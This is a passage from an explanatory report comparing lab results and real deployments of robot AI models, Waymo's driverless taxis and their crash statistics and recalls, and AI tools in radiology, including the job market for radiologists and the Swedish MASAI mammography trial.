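| Insert parts precisely | Franka Duo arms with gripper | 89.6% |

The two light bulb tasks involve the same object and the same hand, yet the robot is far better at one of them. A likely reason is that a bulb already in its socket guides the hand as it turns, while someone putting one in has to find the thread first, and people do this largely by feel. The simple gripper also scores well on precise insertion, so a more human-looking hand doesn't by itself make a robot more dependable. (The tasks differ, so this comparison is loose.)

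The table also shows how little one can learn from a demonstration video. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) correctly reports that the model can seal a zip-lock bag, but it succeeds only 40% of the time, so a film crew would need two or three attempts on average to get a good take. Google says that the robot still needs to move faster.

ER 2 also has trouble judging how much of a task is complete. When asked to place progress in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, it was right 57.4% of the time. It was much better at detecting when an action should stop, scoring 91.3%. Some of this may already be out of date, because Google released a successor on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the new model as Google's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

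All of these results come from companies testing their own models. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by Stanford researchers, is more independent because every team attempts the same 50 household tasks in a realistic simulated home. In 2025, the organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations for training. The winning team adapted π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Some of the gap between that score and the companies' figures is due to longer tasks, and the simulator gets some of the physics wrong. The result also predates π0.7. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a robot which folds shirts successfully 90% of the time would be as reliable at other household tasks.

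### Robots that customers pay for

In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its previous model, π0.6. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. Ultra filmed one robot for a full shift, and it worked autonomously 96.4% of the time. When the robot gets stuck, remote staff take over.

If the shift lasted eight hours and the figure refers to working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes, or roughly two minutes an hour. Ultra doesn't give the number of interventions, which could be two an hour or twenty. One person could in theory look after 27 such robots if no two needed help at once, but many short interruptions would make this much harder than a few long ones. The figure also comes from a single shift that the company chose to show, and Ultra gives no comparison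 with the speed of a human packer.

Both companies made the general model more reliable at their particular jobs by adding recordings of their own work to its general training. At Weave, this halved the number of interventions per load of laundry and cut the number of repeated failed grasps by 42%.

Physical Intelligence has since turned this into a service, which it announced in October in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload demonstrations, adapt the company's latest model, test it on their robots, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, got a two-armed robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Another, Actor, uses an autonomous wheel loader to fill dump trucks at a site in Utah with nobody inside the machine. Customers' tasks vary widely, from laundry to earthmoving. They all start from a general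 model, but each ends up with a robot trained for a particular job, and none has a robot that could both do the laundry and drive the loader.

Some customers also had trouble with their network connections, which matter because most of the robots receive their commands from Physical Intelligence's computers over the internet. A warehouse robot can wait for the connection to return, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil might not be able to.

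### What humanoids do in factories

Humanoids attract most of the attention but do less paid work than other robots. Agility Robotics' Digit has carried plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia for the logistics company GXO since 2024, and Figure says its robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025. These are real but narrow jobs, in which the robot repeats much the same movement all day. Google says it works with more than 100 selected testers, including large industrial automation firms, to bring its models into factories and elsewhere. This doesn't mean that the firms are paying for humanoids to do the work of their staff.

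Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* mentions several recent demonstrations, including Figure's robots sorting packages for hours and unloading a dishwasher, but advises readers to be very skeptical of them. It describes robot AI as still very limited but says this could change quickly.

A viewer usually can't tell from a video who or what is controlling the robot. If a person is operating it remotely, the video shows that the hardware can do the task, but not what the AI can do. If engineers have programmed the movements in advance, the robot may be very dependable but fail if someone moves the table. A learned behaviour can adjust to the moved table, but it may depend on hundreds of demonstrations collected in the same room. Most robots in paid work combine these methods, as Ultra's do when the remote staff take over. The number of parts moved isn't enough to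 judge a claim about a humanoid in a factory. One would also want to know how many hours it worked, how often a person stepped in, and what happened when parts arrived in the wrong place.

### Why bodies lag behind chatbots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was extremely hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and feels difficult to us because we are not very good at it.

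Physical Intelligence tested its models on a "Robot Olympics" inspired by the paradox. The events included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out, and getting through a self-closing door. A child can do all of these, but the company managed them only by training its model separately for each one. π0.7 later matched or came close to those specialised versions without the extra training. So the paradox still describes which tasks are hard, but it doesn't mean they will stay hard or explain what is missing.

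The most common answer is a lack of data. Language models learned from text that billions of people had already written, but somebody has to record a robot's movements. The ten expert operators in the shirt-folding study were among the most experienced 2% at Physical Intelligence and averaged 375 hours of experience. At 375 hours each, about 2,700 people would be needed to record a million hours.

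Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have found a way round this. It trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video filmed by people, with no robot data at this stage. The company reports that adding video alone raised the success rate on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, and that performance improves predictably with every added hour. In one case, 13 minutes of further data were enough for a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

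Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot and has built robots for decades, doubts that this approach can lead to human dexterity. People rely on thousands of touch sensors in their hands to do up a button or find the thread of a screw, and video doesn't record what these sensors detect. Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare sound and pictures. Nobody has done the same for touch, so in his view companies are collecting huge amounts of the wrong data.

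People who believe in scale can answer that robots already do a lot without touch. π0.7 folds laundry and makes coffee using camera images and joint positions as inputs. Its wrist cameras show whether a grasp has worked, which replaces some of what a hand would feel. If Dyna's figures are accurate, video alone can also greatly improve performance on precise work.

This dispute is unresolved. Dyna's figures come from a press release about tasks it chose, and most of the successes elsewhere are with simple grippers on tasks where sight is enough. Brooks's argument concerns hands as capable as ours, and Google's results with such tasks fit his prediction quite well, with 36% for screwing in a bulb and 40% for a zip-lock bag. But those failures could also come from too little data or from imperfect hands. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical robots on the same tasks, one with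 sensors in its fingertips and one without. If the difference in their performance disappears as the amount of video grows, Brooks is wrong about what robots need.

Timing is another difficulty. A chatbot can think for a minute before it answers, but a robot trying to catch a falling cup can't. Most of the robots that run π0.7 need a new command every 20 milliseconds. The model takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to calculate a batch of commands on a powerful graphics chip, and the image generator takes 1.25 seconds on four such chips. The model therefore plans in batches, and Ai and colleagues trained it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Because it plans ahead, the robot may spend half a second carrying out movements that it chose before a cup began to slip. The need to respond quickly also limits the model's size. Developers have greatly improved language models by making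 them larger and letting them reason for longer, but both take time that a robot often doesn't have.

Hardware adds problems that training can't remove. Gears wear and cables stretch, so a movement that was accurate in the first month may miss by a few millimetres in the tenth. Researchers also can't copy a robot a thousand times and let the copies practise overnight, as they can with software, unless they use a simulator and accept its errors.

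Finally, a robot often can't undo its mistakes. A coding agent can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a robot can't reverse a bad cut in a zucchini or a spill of hot coffee on a customer. The Princeton group's distinction between succeeding at least once in several attempts and succeeding every time therefore matters much more for robots than for most software. An 80% success rate is fine for folding shirts, because someone can put the bad ones back in the basket, but it is far too low for carrying a full tray past a toddler.

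### Does general intelligence need a body?

Whether all this counts against the claims that AGI has arrived depends on whether general intelligence includes physical skill. Hendrycks, Morris, Chen and their colleagues all treat the two separately. In their view, a language model that can't screw in a light bulb lacks a skill or a piece of equipment, but is no less intelligent.

Some neuroscientists hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, 2026). They reason that an agent that acts on its surroundings learns what its actions cause, gets meaningful rewards and punishments, and can use this experience to plan. They also point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of chimpanzees, dolphins and octopuses.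 They suggest that language models may already show a *simulated* general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to actual general intelligence.

The appeal to known examples is weak. Everything we agree is intelligent also has cells and a metabolism, but few people would conclude that general intelligence requires them. The argument about feedback is better, but it supports less than it seems to, because Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system broadly. It can be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it has a body of some kind, senses its environment and acts on it. A character in a realistic enough computer game could qualify. Their hypothesis could therefore be true even if nobody ever built a good robot, and it doesn't directly contradict the view that intelligence doesn't need arms and legs.

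Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who took part in the workshop behind that paper, has often said that today's AI understands the physical world less well than a house cat. A cat can judge a jump onto a shelf it has never seen, and no robot moves through an unfamiliar house nearly as easily. But LeCun mainly complains that the models can't predict what will happen in the world, and he thinks machines could learn much of this by watching video. Someone could therefore accept the comparison with the cat and still deny that intelligence requires a body.

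RT-2 could find Taylor Swift, and π0.7 can choose the right utensil for soup, because each began as a model trained on text and pictures. So a system can acquire a lot of usable knowledge about the world before it has a body, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the neuroscientists' view. Their view would gain support if training on robot data made a model better at problems that involve no movement, such as working out from a written description whether a stack of boxes will fall over. That would mean a body had given the model something that text and pictures had not.

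## Waymo's driverless cars: reliable and embodied without being general

A driverless taxi has to get nearly every trip right the first time, unlike a robot that folds shirts. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities. Its cars are more reliable than the household robots but less general. They do only one job, and only in areas that Waymo has mapped, but over hundreds of millions of miles they have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been.

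### Levels of automation and the conditions attached to them

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes the top three levels, at which the car can drive itself.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest |
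| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | Drives itself in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5, full automation | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 adds autonomy, because nobody has to be ready to take the wheel. Moving to level 5 adds generality, because the car is no longer limited to certain conditions. The scale doesn't measure reliability, so a level 5 car could in principle crash often.

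Waymo's cars are at level 4, which means they may drive only within set conditions, including the roads, the weather and the speeds. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A developer can make a car more dependable by shrinking this domain, without improving its driving. On 20 April 2026, for example, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

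### The comparison with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examines the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. Waymo did the research itself, though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The crash data came from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

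The researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the places where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars used, which left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They also raised the human figure for injuries, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police.

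The researchers counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo's cars did significantly better than human drivers on all three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

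Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about 182 crashes with a reported injury, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%. These are the main types, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
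| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. A likely reason is that a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. It reports only one case of a Waymo car hitting the vehicle ahead, and that was in a simulation of what would have happened without the operator. But Waymo's cars might also get hit from behind because they brake when other drivers don't expect it, and the table can't rule that out.

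For serious injuries and deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the estimate is sensitive to chance, and the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

The percentages also depend a lot on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo's injury crashes were 90% less frequent than human drivers' in San Francisco but only 65% less frequent in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

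### Objections to the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes is easy to question because it is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes is about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the correction.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If sober, alert drivers had half as many injury crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 64% lower compared with theirs. Nobody has measured how many miles sober, alert drivers travel, so the figure of half is a guess.

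Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Empty trips could also lower Waymo's injury count, since there is nobody inside to hurt. But a Waymo car's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in it, and crashes in which airbags fired fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

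Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo acknowledges that the researchers couldn't adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. They also lack good public data on human taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who would be a more natural comparison. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares driverless cars with Uber's drivers in San Francisco, but it covers only about a million driverless Waymo miles there. Cruise, a rival company, had a higher crash rate than Waymo, which is a reason not to apply Waymo's record to driverless cars in general.

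Waymo's authorship matters less because the company publishes its mileage and identifies each crash it counts, so outsiders can redo the calculation. They still have to trust the mileage, and Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, using data from all companies that file reports. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, for instance, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper's results point in the same direction as Waymo's, though this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

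On balance, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong. The objections could shrink the advantage, but none appears nearly large enough to eliminate it.

### How many miles would prove it for deaths

Deaths are much harder to assess because they are so rare. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it was no worse. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. The confidence C that the fleet is at least as good as R, and the number of miles needed for it, are then

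C = 1 − Rⁿ

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With C at 0.95 and R at 1 − 0.0000000109, n is 275 million miles. At 95% confidence, dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the same result.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, just short of the required 275 million. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so it must have passed that total in early July. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. Its combined category for serious injuries and deaths contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes freeways, country roads, lorries and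 motorcycles.

Other questions take far more driving to answer. A fleet with a death rate as low as that of human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. If its death rate were 20% lower than the human one, it would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was lower.

These larger figures rely on a bell-curve approximation that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet that is 80% better than people, the formula behind the 11-billion figure gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million a fleet needs even with no deaths. The formula is reasonable for small improvements, where a test would have to include many deaths, but inaccurate for large ones.

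Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and Google's test fleet drove only 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo's fleet now drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only because it is already carrying passengers, so the evidence on deaths is arriving after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Evidence on injuries comes much sooner, because at the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

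In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher replied to Kalra and Paddock that a developer already has some confidence from design reviews and other tests before the first public mile, and that driving adds to it. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

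The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so a bad update could make the cars more dangerous next week without changing the average much.

### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school.

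The cars had usually detected the bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A car waiting for the bus could register that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the way. Waiting for a school bus and not holding it up are both sensible rules, but together they produced the wrong behaviour around children.

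In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update that it had already installed by 17 November. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's schools recorded at least five more violations after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is mildly encouraging, although the schools were closed for part of that time and the police don't see every violation.

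None of these cases appear in the crash statistics, because Waymo knew of no collisions. There were 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 25 cases without a collision are still compatible with a collision risk as high as about 11% per case.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a solution. They were evidently back by November, when California barred them from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall. It reported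 no collisions or injuries from these events, but its impressive safety figures cover only surface streets, so they don't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

A second recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

Waymo's whole fleet runs much the same software, so a wrong rule can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses doesn't change how other people drive. The shared software also lets Waymo correct thousands of cars at once, if the correction works.

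The hardest case to judge happened in January 2026 in Santa Monica, when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a much higher speed. Two federal agencies are investigating.

### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). They answer questions about the scene or suggest what the car should do, but the car keeps driving itself. In rare cases, some of them can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph out of a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi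 operations* (2026) reports that Waymo has used this only in training. Tesla, by contrast, told Congress that its remote staff occasionally drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its cars ask for help. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies, complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance. Staffing does, however, limit how much help the cars could have received. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so even staff who were never idle could have spent less than two minutes on each ride on average.

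By SAE's definition the cars are still autonomous, because nobody has to take over the driving. If autonomy is instead measured by how far a system gets without human help, they are more autonomous in avoiding crashes than in completing trips. A car brakes for a child by itself, and no remote worker could react in time to do it instead, but it may need advice to get past a blocked street. If the connection failed, a car waiting for advice might strand its passengers, but that is much less dangerous than losing the connection to a car that needed someone else to steer.

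The number of requests per thousand miles would settle much of this argument, and Waymo could publish it tomorrow.

### From the first demonstrations to a paid service

In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2023 it received permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco. Getting from the desert course to a public service in one city therefore took about 15 years, and adding a second large city took almost three more.

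Growth was much faster after that. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek suggested that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026. The actual figure that February was a little over 400,000.

Some of the early delay doesn't apply to software agents. Waymo had to be extremely reliable before it could remove its first safety driver, whereas coding agents were useful while programmers still checked their work. Agents also don't need new vehicles to serve more customers, so one that became dependable could spread in weeks.

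The comparison fits better when an agent's mistakes are hard to undo, as with payments, deleted records or medical orders. Suppose a bank will let an agent move money unsupervised only if it makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 transfers. By the same shortcut, the bank needs about 30,000 transfers in a row without a serious mistake. In the Princeton tests, an agent attempted each of 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if every run succeeded, the failure rate could still be above 2%.

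Running thirty thousand simulated transfers may take an afternoon, whereas Waymo's cars had to cover their miles at the speed of traffic. Making the test resemble the real work takes longer. One mile of city driving is a fair guide to the next, but an agent that handles ordinary transfers well may never have processed a forged invoice. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new model needs at least some retesting. So for this kind of work, a delay of years between a convincing demonstration and unsupervised use wouldn't be surprising, even if the same agent had been drafting the payments for a clerk to approve all along.

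## Radiology: AI that reads scans and the demand for radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do this better than people within five years, or ten at most. He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

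The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton didn't object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about reading images, while the advice made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job. The advice was also risky because of the time it takes to train. American radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started in 2016 would have qualified around 2022, in the middle of a shortage.

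Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had overestimated the speed of change. He still thinks he was right about the direction, but now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). He hasn't become more cautious about other occupations, and said that December that AI would soon be able to replace "many, many jobs" and could already do so in call centres (Fortune, 2025).

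### Products, vacancies and pay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 devices on the agency's list at the end of 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

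These numbers are a poor measure of how much the products help patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* notes that 1,376 of the 1,430 went through the FDA's lighter procedure, in which a maker mainly has to show that a device is comparable to one already on the market. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Only three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

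Meanwhile, the job market for American radiologists has been very good. The training figure below comes from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and the others come from Quiroz-Gutierrez.

| United States | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Case loads | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Training places offered | A record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% |
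| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |

The rise in pay is smaller after inflation. Mousa puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, a figure apparently from an earlier survey, and says this was 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth.

The figures don't show that AI created the demand either. The US population has aged and more people have health insurance, so doctors would have ordered more scans anyway. The supply of radiologists also responds slowly to demand. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts that their number will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 if training places stay at their 2024 level. Case loads grew by about that much in seven years. Without AI, hospitals might have wanted even more radiologists. The figures do rule out Hinton's scenario,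 in which radiologists trained after 2016 would have had no work.

The Royal College of Radiologists says that Britain needs 2,300 more radiologists just to meet current demand, and that "AI does not mean we need fewer doctors" (Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR*). Yet 36% of radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% the year before, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. A hospital can be short of doctors and still have no money to hire them, so a fall in hiring wouldn't by itself be evidence of automation.

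The people who operate the scanners are also scarce, and software that reads scans can't do the physical parts of their job, such as helping a patient with a broken hip onto the table. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technologists.

### Why good image reading was not enough

A typical radiology product answers one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a broken rib. A pneumonia detector won't flag a tumour in the same image. Mousa reports that products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of all products, although these conditions account for a minority of scans. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of products and combine their answers. These products have expert skill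 but hardly any generality.

Many models are also less reliable at hospitals that didn't supply their training data, where differences in scanners and record-keeping can reduce accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. Of the 2024 products whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurry or ambiguous images out of the training data, though those are the ones doctors most need help with. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

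Even an accurate product may not improve the work of the doctor who uses it. In the 1990s, early software for finding breast cancer did well in trials, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, then paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

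Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, radiologists using it found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a group without it found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because the radiologists assumed that an image with nothing flagged showed no cancer. Doctors who check everything themselves save less time. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that AI makes some mistakes no human would, so somebody has to evaluate its individual decisions.

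British departments have had a similar experience. Three quarters of them now use AI, most often to highlight features on scans, but few report that it saves work. The best result is for drafting reports, where 24% of the departments that use AI say their workload has fallen (AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*).

American law and insurance also keep a doctor in the process. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses made by software alone, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The FDA does allow autonomous products but requires much more evidence for them, including proof that they will reject images they can't handle. One product it has allowed, IDx-DR, looks for eye damage from diabetes. It can be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed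 with that damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Like Waymo's cars, it works alone only under set conditions. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics have followed the rules.

Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" (AuntMinnie, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*). If he is right, radiologists' jobs depend partly on a payment rule that Congress could change. But his claim is hard to accept for radiology as a whole, because so few products have evidence on patients' outcomes. It is more plausible for screening mammograms, where the research is much better.

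Another reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, discussed results with other doctors, taught, and checked whether the requested scan was the right one. This figure is old and doesn't describe every radiologist. As a reader of Mousa's essay objected, many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images, and AI threatens that kind of job far more.

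Finally, doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper or faster. This happened around 2000, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. In the United States, the typical wait for an X-ray report on a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also improved in those years, so digital images don't explain all of the increase. But a scan with a three-day wait is useless for many decisions, so halving the wait gave doctors reasons to order scans they wouldn't have ordered before.

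### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can take over some of this work comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. In Sweden's regular breast screening for women, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this system with one in which AI determined how many radiologists were needed.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women aged 40 to 74 to one system or the other. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University).

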